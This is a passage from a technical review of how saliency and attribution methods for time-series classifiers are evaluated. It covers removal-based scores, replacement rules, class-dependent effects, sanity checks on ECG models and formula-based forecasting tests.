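$$\mathrm{DDS}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\,w_i}{\sum_{i=2}^{n}w_i},\qquad w_i=\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

The first step is the intact recording, where the gap is zero. A made-up example with four removals gives a DDS of 0.43:

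| Removals | Least important first | Most important first | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.008 |

With 2.5 per cent stretches there are 20 removals, and the first five account for about two thirds of the available weight. A DDS of 1 means one stretch alone determines the result and the map ranks it first. A negative DDS means the map ranks the stretches backwards.

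The Perturbation Effect Size, or PES, measures consistency. It is the share of recordings with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one, so 90 positive and 10 negative out of 100 give 0.8. The Consistency-Magnitude-Index, or CMI, is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

$$\mathrm{CMI}=\frac{2\,|\mathrm{DDS}|\,|\mathrm{PES}|}{|\mathrm{DDS}|+|\mathrm{PES}|}$$

An average DDS of 0.43 and a PES of 0.8 give a CMI of 0.56. If DDS and PES have opposite signs, the CMI is set to zero.

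The CMI's use of absolute values is a weakness. A map with a DDS of −0.43 and a PES of −0.8 also gets 0.56, so the CMI does not distinguish a good map from one that is consistently backwards. Šimić and colleagues reason that a reversed map still separates important from unimportant cells and that the user can reverse it. But the user must check the sign of the DDS to know to do this, and the combined score hides that sign.

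The CMI was tested on an untrained ResNet, where every explanation was expected to be noise, and the scores were close to zero. But an untrained network still computes a function of its input, and a saliency map can describe that function faithfully. With extreme replacement values, feature ablation had a CMI of 0.0059 on the untrained network, compared with 0.0001 for random attributions. The CMI was low mainly because the network's output hardly changed, so the test gives little evidence about whether the CMI can identify a bad map.

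### How far the replacement changes the result

For each replacement rule, Šimić and colleagues recorded the highest CMI that any attribution method reached. For one ResNet trained on FordA, the highest CMI was 0.451 when they repeated the last value before the gap, 0.401 with zeros, 0.230 with full-strength random noise and 0.000 with extreme values. Someone who tried only extreme values would have concluded that none of the methods worked.

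No rule was best everywhere. These are the winners for 2.5 per cent stretches, averaged over five trained networks:

| Network | Data | Best replacement | Highest CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | FordA | straight line across the gap | 0.453 |
| ResNet | FordB | average of the removed stretch | 0.526 |
| ResNet | Wafer | Laplace filter | 0.460 |
| ResNet | Fetal heart, first set | copy of the preceding stretch | 0.813 |
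| Inception | Fetal heart, first set | zero or the recording's average | 0.716 |
| LSTM | Fetal heart, first set | values copied from both sides | 0.772 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Fetal heart, first set | original values mixed with noise | 0.834 |
| Vision transformer | Fetal heart, first set | zero or the recording's average | 0.773 |

The last five rows all use the same recordings, so the best replacement depends on what the network has learned as well as the data. Šimić and colleagues conclude that a generative model trained to fill gaps with realistic values may also fail as a replacement rule, because it is trained on the data without any information about the network.

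The recommended default replacements are zero, the recording's average and the Laplace filter, but these are less varied than they look. The recordings had already been scaled to an average of zero, so the first two rules are the same, and their published scores are identical. The Laplace filter replaces each reading with $x_{i-1}-2x_i+x_{i+1}$, which measures how sharply the curve bends. For a smooth wave with 50 readings per cycle, the result is under 2 per cent of the original height, so it is also close to zero. On the fetal heart recordings with Inception, the filter scored 0.714 and zero scored 0.716. A varied set of replacements needs at least one rule of another kind.

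Smoothing did badly overall because it leaves the main shape of the signal in place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, for images, the replacements that remove information most effectively also push the input away from the training data fastest. Neither study found a replacement that, for every network, removes information effectively and keeps the input close to the training data.

### Feature ablation ahead, with some help

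Šimić and colleagues ranked the methods under every replacement rule and took a weighted average of the ranks. They weighted each rule by the square of its highest CMI, so a rule under which no method does well has little effect on the average. In their illustration, a rule with a highest CMI of 0.451 gets 84 times the weight of one with 0.049.

The table gives ranks among the ten methods that work on every network, averaged over the five datasets and both stretch lengths. A rank of 1 is best. Input × gradient multiplies each derivative by the corresponding reading. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the recording.

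| Method | Inception | ResNet | LSTM | Multilayer perceptron | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Input × gradient | 3.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Plain gradient | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| LIME | 6.7 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
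| Random control | 9.9 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

Feature ablation leads on four of the five networks, and Integrated Gradients is never far behind. DeepLIFT is second on ResNet but close to random on the vision transformer. Grad-CAM works only on the two convolutional networks, where it comes close to feature ablation. It overtakes feature ablation with the longer stretches, probably because its maps are blurred.

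The weighting favours feature ablation to some extent. Captum's version replaces cells with zero by default, so it should do well when the test also uses zeros. That raises the highest CMI for zero, which gives zero more weight in the final ranking and so helps feature ablation. This bias is unlikely to explain such a large and steady lead, but recomputing the ranking without zero and its near-copies would show how much it contributes.

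The advice to avoid KernelSHAP also needs qualifying. Šimić and colleagues used Captum's default settings and did not test Shapley value sampling. KernelSHAP probably performed poorly because it used too few model runs, as in the benchmark by Turbé and colleagues.

### One class responds and the other does not

Suppose a machine fault shows up as a short burst on an otherwise flat trace, and a network gives a faulty recording a 95 per cent probability of "faulty". A good map marks the burst, and replacing the burst with zeros lowers the probability to 5 per cent. The network gives a healthy recording a 95 per cent probability of "healthy". Replacing any part of this recording with zeros changes nothing because it is already flat, so even a perfect map fails the test on healthy recordings.

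Comparing the two removal orders does not help, since both curves stay flat. The average score also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If maps score 0.8 on faulty recordings and 0 on healthy ones, the average is 0.4 on a balanced test set and 0.04 on one with 5 per cent faulty recordings, although the maps are equally good in both cases.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this effect in four one-channel datasets: FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices, which has seven classes. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each and explained up to 300 test recordings per class with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion. Their removal score is the average gap between the two curves, without the extra weight on early steps. They subtract a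 penalty for differences between classes, which for two classes with average scores $D_0$ and $D_1$ gives

$$D_{\text{adjusted}}=\bar D-\tfrac12\,|D_1-D_0|$$

With equally many recordings in each class, $\bar D$ is halfway between $D_0$ and $D_1$, and subtracting half the difference leaves the smaller of the two. The adjusted score is therefore the score of the worse class, and the better class must have scored $2\bar D-D_{\text{adjusted}}$. Applied to the published figures, this gives:

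| Data and network | Replacement | Method | Average score | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | zero | occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | zero | Integrated Gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | random noise | occlusion | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer, ResNet | local average | occlusion | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |
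| Wafer, InceptionTime | random noise | occlusion | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 |

Nearly all of the good average on FordA came from one class. Across all 180 combinations of the three two-class datasets, two networks, five methods and six main replacement rules, the worse class never scored above 0.048. In the last row, removing the readings ranked least important did far more damage than removing those ranked most important, but only for one class.

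Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with certain classes. To explore this, they also replaced readings with nine constants from −2 to 2. The best constant for FordA and FordB was usually 0.5, but even then the worse class never scored above 0.010 on FordA or 0.039 on FordB. The results fit the explanation but don't prove it. A more direct check would be to feed the network a recording containing only the replacement value and see which class it predicts.

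On FordA, Šimić and colleagues found that ResNet seemed to rely on fewer readings to recognise an engine symptom than to recognise its absence, so removing a few top-ranked stretches had more effect on recordings with the symptom. The best replacement rule also differed between the two classes. Explanations for a class can therefore score badly because the evidence is spread out, even if the replacement value does not resemble that class.

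### When removal and planted signals disagree

A low score for one class could also mean that the maps are worse for that class. To test this, the same group built data for which the correct map is known. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), every recording has one channel and 150 time steps of random noise, with one pattern at a random place. The pattern is a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, and both classes contain the same kind. In four datasets the pattern is twice as strong in class 1, and in the other four it is twice as long, covering 60 steps instead of 30.

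They explained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Accuracy was at least 90 per cent except for InceptionTime on pulses of different strength, where it was 72 per cent. They then scored each saliency map in two ways. The removal test used zeros or noise to replace as many readings as the pattern contained. The planted-signal score was the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that a random map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Without rescaling, a random map would score 0.4 on the long patterns and 0.2 on the short ones.

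In seven of the eight datasets, maps matched the planted pattern better in class 1, which had the stronger or longer pattern, but the removal test gave class 0 the better score in six of the eight. A map that did well on one test was hardly more likely to do well on the other. For individual recordings, the average rank correlation between the two scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 depending on the dataset and class.

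The two tests agreed best on level shifts, where both gave fairly low scores and the gap between the classes was small. The maps probably concentrated on the edges of the shift, where the level changes. They therefore missed most of the planted region, and replacing single readings had little effect on the output.

Baer and colleagues show that a difference in strength or length is enough to produce the effect, but not exactly how. Resemblance to the replacement value cannot be the whole explanation. Removing part of a strong pattern makes it look like a weak one, but the reverse is not true. By that reasoning, class 1 should react more to removal, yet class 0 usually had the better removal score.

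The planted-signal scores also have a class bias. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference multiplies the averaged gradients by the reading, so a pattern twice as strong stands out more clearly from the noise in the map, regardless of how the network uses it. For occlusion on ResNet, the score rose from 0.308 for the weak sine wave to 0.681 for the strong one.

The networks may also have used information outside the pattern. Baer and colleagues scaled every recording to the same overall spread after adding the pattern. A strong level shift increases the spread more than a weak one, so scaling reduces the surrounding noise to a standard deviation of about 0.71, compared with 0.90 for a weak shift. A classifier that measured only the noise in the 90 steps outside the pattern would be right about 94 per cent of the time, and a faithful map of it would get a very poor planted-signal score.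 Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building planted-signal tests, warns about this kind of shortcut, where the way the data are built gives the classes different signal statistics.

The disagreement shows that a good removal score is poor evidence that a map marks the pattern that distinguishes the classes. Even when a map matches that pattern well, the match is poor evidence that the network relies on the marked cells. The disagreement therefore does not prove that the removal test was wrong.

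### What changes with several channels

Šimić and colleagues tried their procedure on one multichannel dataset, Epilepsy. Its three channels record motion of the right hand in three directions, and its classes are seizures, walking, running and sawing. They divided each channel into segments separately, then ranked the segments from all channels together. Of five replacement rules, zero and full-strength noise gave the highest CMI. Input × gradient ranked first and DeepLIFT second. Feature ablation, which ranked first overall on single-channel data, was not in the top two. Because the test used only one network and one dataset, it demonstrates the procedure but does not give a reliable ranking of the methods.

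There is firmer multichannel evidence that the choice of replacement values can change which explanation scores better. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compared SHAP using a zero reference with SHAP using the average recording as its reference. On the eight-channel Military Press data with MiniRocket, the zero reference scored better when the test replaced cells with the overall average or standard random noise, but the average reference scored better when the test used local averages or noise matched to the dataset. For most pairs of dataset and classifier, however, the replacement and the reference made little difference.

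Class-dependent effects should also occur with several channels, because they arise from what the network has learned about the replacement value. The drift towards class 0 that Serramazza and colleagues saw under added noise is an example. None of the three 2025 studies measured the size of the effect on multichannel recordings.

Removing data from one of several channels can also create a problem that doesn't arise with a single channel. Filling a gap in one ECG lead with a copy of the preceding stretch keeps that lead looking natural on its own, but its beats may no longer line up with those in the other eleven leads, and the network may react to the mismatch. Replacing the same stretch in all the leads would avoid this, but the test could then no longer show whether a saliency map had picked the right lead.

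The test also takes more computation. Dividing each lead of a twelve-lead recording into stretches of 2.5 per cent gives 480 pieces. Removing half of them one by one, in both orders, takes 480 model runs for one map and one replacement rule. Testing ten methods with five rules each would take 24,000 runs per recording.

### Which remedies have worked

The evidence most clearly supports running the test in both removal orders. Doing so exposed the extreme replacement values that gave every method a CMI of zero on FordA. It also needs no retraining, unlike the scheme that trains the network on corrupted signals, but it does not reveal class-dependent effects.

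Using several replacement values protects against one unlucky choice. With their weighted average, Šimić and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of methods for short and long stretches, and the random control always came last. This shows that the ranking is stable, but nobody has checked it against a known answer. AMEE also averages over several replacements. Some authors now report the results for each replacement separately, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) gives removal scores under three kinds of replacement, and *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) uses three replacement rules with random and reversed rankings as controls. The choice of score can likewise affect the result, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution*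 (2026), a reporting guide, recommends using several different measures and stating openly where they disagree.

Reporting results per class reliably reveals the problem that Baer and colleagues found, and the test already produces the numbers needed. The penalty term measures the problem without repairing it. On FordA with InceptionTime and zero replacement, it reduces the score for occlusion from 0.205 to −0.001 and for SmoothGrad from 0.051 to 0.001. SmoothGrad then ranks higher, but the difference is meaningless, and the useful comparison within the responsive class is lost.

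With many classes, the penalty can also be too mild. If six classes score 0.4 and the seventh scores 0, the adjusted score is still 0.29. Readers can't tell from that number that the test failed completely for one class, but they could if all seven scores were listed.

A more direct remedy would be to choose the replacement to suit the recording. Baer and colleagues suggest replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* describes a similar test. It averages the recordings in each class and takes replacement values from the average for which the model gives the predicted class the lowest probability. A flat healthy trace would then contain pieces of a faulty one, and the prediction could change. But inserting a fault adds evidence as well as removing it, so a large change need not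 mean that the original readings mattered. No one has yet shown that this test gives equally reliable scores for every class.

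## Twelve methods compared on 90 heart-recording models

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attribution methods on multichannel heart recordings, using a removal test and three other checks. SmoothGrad did best on two of the checks but was one of three methods that failed another.

### Ninety models of a single heartbeat

The team collected 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients at the university hospital in Utrecht. Software had already reduced each ten-second recording to a median beat, a single representative heartbeat with less noise. The networks received eight of the twelve leads. This lost no information because the other four can be calculated from leads I and II.

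Arends and colleagues trained a separate residual convolutional network to classify whether each of nine diagnoses was present. They trained each network ten times from different random starting weights, which gave 90 models. They explained the models' predictions on 1,351 test recordings from 250 patients, producing more than 1.5 million maps.

The models were accurate, with an average AUROC (another name for AUC) over 0.95 for every diagnosis. The area under the precision-recall curve was above 0.85 for eight diagnoses but only 0.64 for sinus bradycardia, a slow heart rate. A single beat does not show the time until the next one, so the network probably relies on indirect signs of heart rate, such as the length of the QT interval. Similarly, doctors recognise atrial fibrillation by an irregular rhythm and a missing P wave (the small bump before the main spike), but a median beat can show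 only the missing P wave. For these two diagnoses, nobody can say in advance which cells a correct map should mark.

### Agreement between methods

Arends and colleagues smoothed each map along the time axis and calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of maps for the same model and recording. The correlation is 1 for two maps of the same shape and near 0 for unrelated maps.

Methods with similar formulas tended to agree. Among those that compare the input with a reference, correlations ranged from 0.34 for DeepSHAP to 0.96 between GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies, which are nearly the same calculation. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad also agreed well. Most class activation maps, however, had correlations below 0.10 even with each other. Correlations between families were low, except for one of 0.37 between Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.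 Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's.

Two methods can mark the same cells and still have a low correlation. If one map scores four cells +1, −1, 0 and 0, and another gives the absolute values, 1, 1, 0 and 0, both mark the first two cells, but their correlation is zero. Arends and colleagues use this comparison to describe how the methods relate, not to test which ones are right. It does show that researchers cannot swap one method for another and expect the same result.

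### Agreement between training runs

The next check compared maps from the same method across the ten models for each diagnosis. Most methods had average correlations between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, at 0.82. Averages varied little between diagnoses, from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened heart wall) to 0.62 for first-degree AV block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers.

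Arends and colleagues count low agreement against the methods. They cite an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires identical maps for networks that give the same output for every possible input. But networks can be equally accurate without meeting that condition. Right bundle branch block, for example, shows up as an extra peak in lead V1 and as a broad downward wave in leads I and V6. One training run could produce a network that relies on V1 and another could produce one that relies on V6, and faithful maps of the two networks would have little in common.

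High agreement can also be misleading. A procedure that ignores the model and marks the steepest parts of the trace would produce the same map for all ten models and get a perfect score of 1.

An experimenter could test whether the method or the models cause a disagreement by hiding the same parts of the recording from two models. If hiding V1, V6 or any other region affects both models' outputs similarly, but their maps differ, the method is more likely the cause. Arends and colleagues did not make this comparison.

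The result still matters to anyone who uses maps to learn about a disease rather than about a network. A pattern that appears in one model's map but not in another's is weak evidence of a new sign of illness, even if both maps are faithful. It would be safer to explain models from several training runs and look for patterns that their maps share.

### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. The gradient map of a linear model, for example, consists of the model's weights, so new weights give a new map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original.

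Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps after Adebayo and colleagues had fully scrambled the network. They compared these methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in a photograph without using a model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the original ones, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once.

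Arends and colleagues applied the test to one model, for atrial fibrillation. The correlation with the original map fell for every method within the first three steps, as quickly as the model's AUROC. For most methods, the correlation ended near zero. For plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, it fell more slowly, and some remained after the researchers had randomised the whole network. They conclude that these three methods do not depend entirely on what the model has learned.

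The two studies disagree about several methods:

| Method | Image networks | Heart-recording network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | map changes | some resemblance remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | map hardly changes | some resemblance remains |
| Guided Grad-CAM | map hardly changes | almost no resemblance |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | almost no resemblance |
| Integrated Gradients | signs change, outline remains | almost no resemblance |

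Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that a method's result on a sanity check depends on the task and data. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the way the random weights are drawn also affects the result.

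Discarding the signs of gradients may explain the result for plain gradients and SmoothGrad on heart recordings. Arends and colleagues used the Captum library, whose plain gradient function returns absolute values by default. Suppose that gradients have random signs but are three times as large in the fifth of the beat around the main spike as elsewhere, whatever the weights. Signed maps from two unrelated networks would then have an average correlation of zero, but their absolute values would have a correlation of about 0.30. If the team kept the default, the remaining resemblance could reflect the shape of the heartbeat. Guided Backpropagation needs another explanation, because Captum keeps its signs.

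Gradients can follow the shape of the input even in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at edges. In a heart recording, the steep sides of the main spike are the equivalent of edges.

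### Why a pass earns no ranking

The size of the remaining correlation is a poor guide to which method is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an almost perfect result. A method that returned new random scores every time would pass the test because its maps before and after scrambling would be unrelated, but neither map would explain anything. For the same reason, a noisy method has an advantage over a smooth one.

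Faithful maps may also need to keep some resemblance to the originals after a model's weights are scrambled. If the early layers ignore part of the input, that part stays irrelevant however an experimenter scrambles the later layers. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. If two groups of units are equally large but one has activations ten times as strong, the weaker group contributes more to the next unit only about 6 per cent of the time under random weights. Skip connections in residual networks add further stability by carrying signals past the scrambled weights. Binder and colleagues found that the outputs of a ResNet with one scrambled layer still correlated strongly with the original outputs, so an accurate explanation should not have changed much.

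The last argument applies only partly to the heart model. It is also a residual network, but its AUROC collapsed within three steps, so its predictions did change. The other arguments apply until the experimenter reaches the first layers.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether a map responds to the weights. By that standard, all 12 methods in the heart study pass, since every correlation dropped sharply. They also found a conflict much like SmoothGrad's. Guided Backpropagation did badly when they scrambled the weights of image networks, yet beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they covered the highest-scored regions of the image.

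SmoothGrad's maps may partly follow the shape of the heartbeat, which would explain both why they agree across training runs and why they keep some resemblance after scrambling. They could still be useful, because networks often need the steep parts of the beat. Comparing maps from pairs of untrained networks would show how much of the 0.82 agreement comes from the heartbeat alone.

### A removal test that suits SmoothGrad

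For the removal test, Arends and colleagues ranked the cells by absolute score and replaced the top 1 per cent at a time until they had replaced 30 per cent. Each new value came from a straight line between neighbouring readings, with some random noise. They measured the AUROC after every step. These are the approximate values at the end:

| Method that chose the cells | AUROC after replacing 30% |
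|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 |
| Plain gradient, input × gradient, DeepSHAP | 0.65 |
| Most other methods | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad's choices left the models performing no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), while Grad-CAM's reduced performance only slightly. DeepSHAP's good result is consistent with that of Turbé and colleagues, who found that it performed best on heart recordings for the convolutional network.

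The noise probably helped SmoothGrad. Neighbouring readings are nearly equal, so a straight line across an isolated gap hardly alters the trace. Most of the change must then come from the noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is small, replacing a set of cells $A$ changes the class score by a random amount with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta S_c)\approx\sigma^2\sum_{(i,t)\in A}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right)^2$$

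The cells with the largest gradients do the most damage by this formula. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, so it comes close to predicting the result of this test. That is different from finding the evidence for a diagnosis, as Samek and colleagues pointed out for gradients in general.

The noise may also be larger than Arends and colleagues suggest. They call its standard deviation of 0.25 small, but if the recordings are in millivolts, that is about the height of a large P wave.

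### Scattered cells or whole stretches

Grad-CAM gives all eight leads the same score at each time step, and its maps are blurred because the network halves the time axis after every two layers. The top 30 per cent of cells, which are the ones replaced, will therefore usually form one or two solid blocks. Gradient maps are more jagged, and their top cells are spread over the beat.

This difference in pattern could affect the AUROC regardless of the quality of the maps. The network's first filters cover seven time steps in eight leads, or 56 cells. If 30 per cent of all cells are altered at random positions, practically every such window contains altered cells, 17 on average. If the same number of altered cells form one block across all the leads, nearly 70 per cent of the windows contain none.

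It is unclear whether scattered replacements do more damage. A network might tolerate light noise everywhere better than the complete loss of one wave. Song and colleagues found that a solid rectangle did far more harm than scattered pixels, but their networks had been retrained on the altered images and could learn to fill small gaps. The networks in the heart study were not retrained on altered recordings.

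Two random controls, one with scattered cells and one with blocks, would help to settle the question, but Arends and colleagues report neither. If 30 per cent of scattered random cells also brought the AUROC close to 0.50, SmoothGrad's lead would mean little. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* includes a random control. Removing the top 20 per cent of features lowered that model's confidence by 42.6 per cent, while using random scores lowered it by 12.4 per cent, almost a third as much.

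### A heart study in which Grad-CAM wins

Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, reached nearly the opposite ranking. They trained an 18-layer residual network on eight-second, single-lead recordings to detect two kinds of premature beat, which start in either the upper or lower chambers of the heart. The dataset labels every beat, so they could check whether a map marked the abnormal ones.

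They scored 11 methods in three ways. If the abnormal beats contained $n$ readings, they compared those with the $n$ highest-scored readings, dividing the number of readings in both sets by the number in either. They also counted how often the highest score fell in an abnormal beat. Finally, in a removal test, they replaced windows of 16 readings with each window's own average, in both orders, and measured the area between the two curves.

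| Method | Overlap with abnormal beats | Top score in an abnormal beat | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.219 | 0.590 | 0.879 |
| Input × gradient | 0.218 | 0.574 | 0.875 |
| Plain gradient | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 |
| Random control | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |

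Grad-CAM leads on all three, though its lead over Integrated Gradients in the removal test is negligible. Plain gradients do badly in that test, where the replacement removes the detail in a whole stretch without adding noise. This fits the idea that they benefited from the noise in the Utrecht test.

The task also suits Grad-CAM better, because a blurred map can pick out one odd beat among several, though it can't separate the waves within a beat. The overlap score also favours blurred maps. It counts the whole beat as correct, including the flat parts, so a map that marked only the main spike of the right beat would score lower. Grad-CAM's overlap of 0.485 means that about 65 per cent of its chosen readings lie in abnormal beats, compared with 37 per cent for Integrated Gradients and 20 per cent for random scores.

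The overlap also does not measure faithfulness directly. A premature beat from the upper chambers can look normal and stand out only because it comes early. To detect such a beat, a network has to compare its timing with the beats around it, so a faithful map could mark those beats too.

Guided Backpropagation, which the table leaves out, has the same three scores as plain gradients to four decimal places. This casts some doubt on the software, because the two methods should differ in a network like this one. Guided Backpropagation's change to the backward pass probably had no effect. Suh and colleagues also tried raw and absolute scores for every method and reported only the better result, which makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

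### Doctors as judges

*Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* (Storås, Mæland and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on a network that predicted measurements of the heartbeat, such as the length of an interval or the height of a wave. Medical experts' judgments of the maps disagreed considerably with the results of removal tests. Some methods were clearly inferior, and the best one depended on the measurement.

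Measurements suit this comparison because a doctor knows which part of the recording each one comes from. The height of a wave, for example, can be read only from that wave and the level around it. But a network may also use other parts of the recording. The QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so a network could estimate it partly from the distance between beats, and a doctor would give a low score to a map that correctly showed this.

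Doctors have even less basis for judging a map when they do not know the signs themselves. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, trained a network to predict a patient's sex and showed doctors its Grad-CAM maps. They concluded from the doctors' comments that the maps gave no meaningful information and were not useful in the clinic. The study used one method and an unusual task, so its conclusion may not apply to maps of familiar diseases.

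Ratings for a familiar disease are only slightly more favorable. Arends and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Riek and colleagues in which clinicians gave maps for detecting heart attacks from ambulance recordings an average rating of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. According to the review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, clinicians tend to find such maps "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, and seldom change a patient's treatment because of them.

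A saliency map that reassures doctors may not help them if it would look the same when the model is wrong. For many diagnoses, a map that always highlights the main spike will seem sensible to a cardiologist. A more demanding study would give doctors both correct and incorrect predictions and measure whether the maps help them catch the errors.

Even a faithful saliency map doesn't show which feature of a highlighted wave the network used. If the map highlights the T wave, the last large wave of the beat, the network could have used its height, its shape or when it ends. Arends and colleagues therefore place saliency maps at the lowest useful level of a six-level scale of explanations, where level 0 is "no explanation" and level 5 is expert-level reasoning. To reach higher levels, they suggest counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the recording that change the prediction, for instance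 one with a shorter gap between the P wave and the main spike.

In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025), medical professionals preferred saliency maps to counterfactual displays because the maps corresponded more clearly to the way they read a recording. That preference concerns ease of use and does not show which kind of explanation is more faithful. Arends and colleagues' experiments do not show this either, because they did not include any counterfactual method.

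## Tests in which the right answer follows from the model's formula

A planted-signal test controls the data, but the network may still use cells outside the planted region. In a stricter test, the experimenter also controls the model by writing it as a formula. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran a test of this kind when they tried Dynamask on a sum of squares. If the formula is $S=3x_1$, it seems that $x_2$ should score zero, though this is less clear when the inputs are correlated, as readings in a signal nearly always are.

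### Three forecasting formulas

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a paper from July, uses forecasting models that fit on one line. The input is one channel at two time steps, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model predicts the value at step 3:

$$f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_2=\beta x_2+\gamma x_1,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma\,(x_2-\delta x_1)$$

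For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the data follow $x_2=\delta x_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The data for $f_3$ have no noise, so $x_2=\delta x_1$ in every recording. The bracket is therefore zero, and $f_3$ makes the same forecasts as $f_1$.

The paper sets two criteria for the scores:

1. On-manifold evaluation: two models that agree on all data that can occur must get the same scores.
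2. Conditional separation: an input must score zero if it gives no further information about the output once the other inputs are known.

By these criteria, $x_1$ should score zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero for $f_2$. In $f_1$, the first reading is correlated with the forecast only through the second.

The published scores are consistent with $\gamma=\delta=0.5$. With those values and $\beta=1$, a recording with $x_1=2$ must have $x_2=1$, and both $f_1$ and $f_3$ forecast 1. But the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 for $f_1$ and $-\gamma\delta=-0.25$ for $f_3$. The extra term therefore changes the gradient map of every recording without changing any forecast on real data.

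These are the absolute scores of $x_1$, averaged over recordings. TimeSHAP and ShapTime are versions of SHAP for sequences, and TS-MULE is a version of LIME.

| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
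| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

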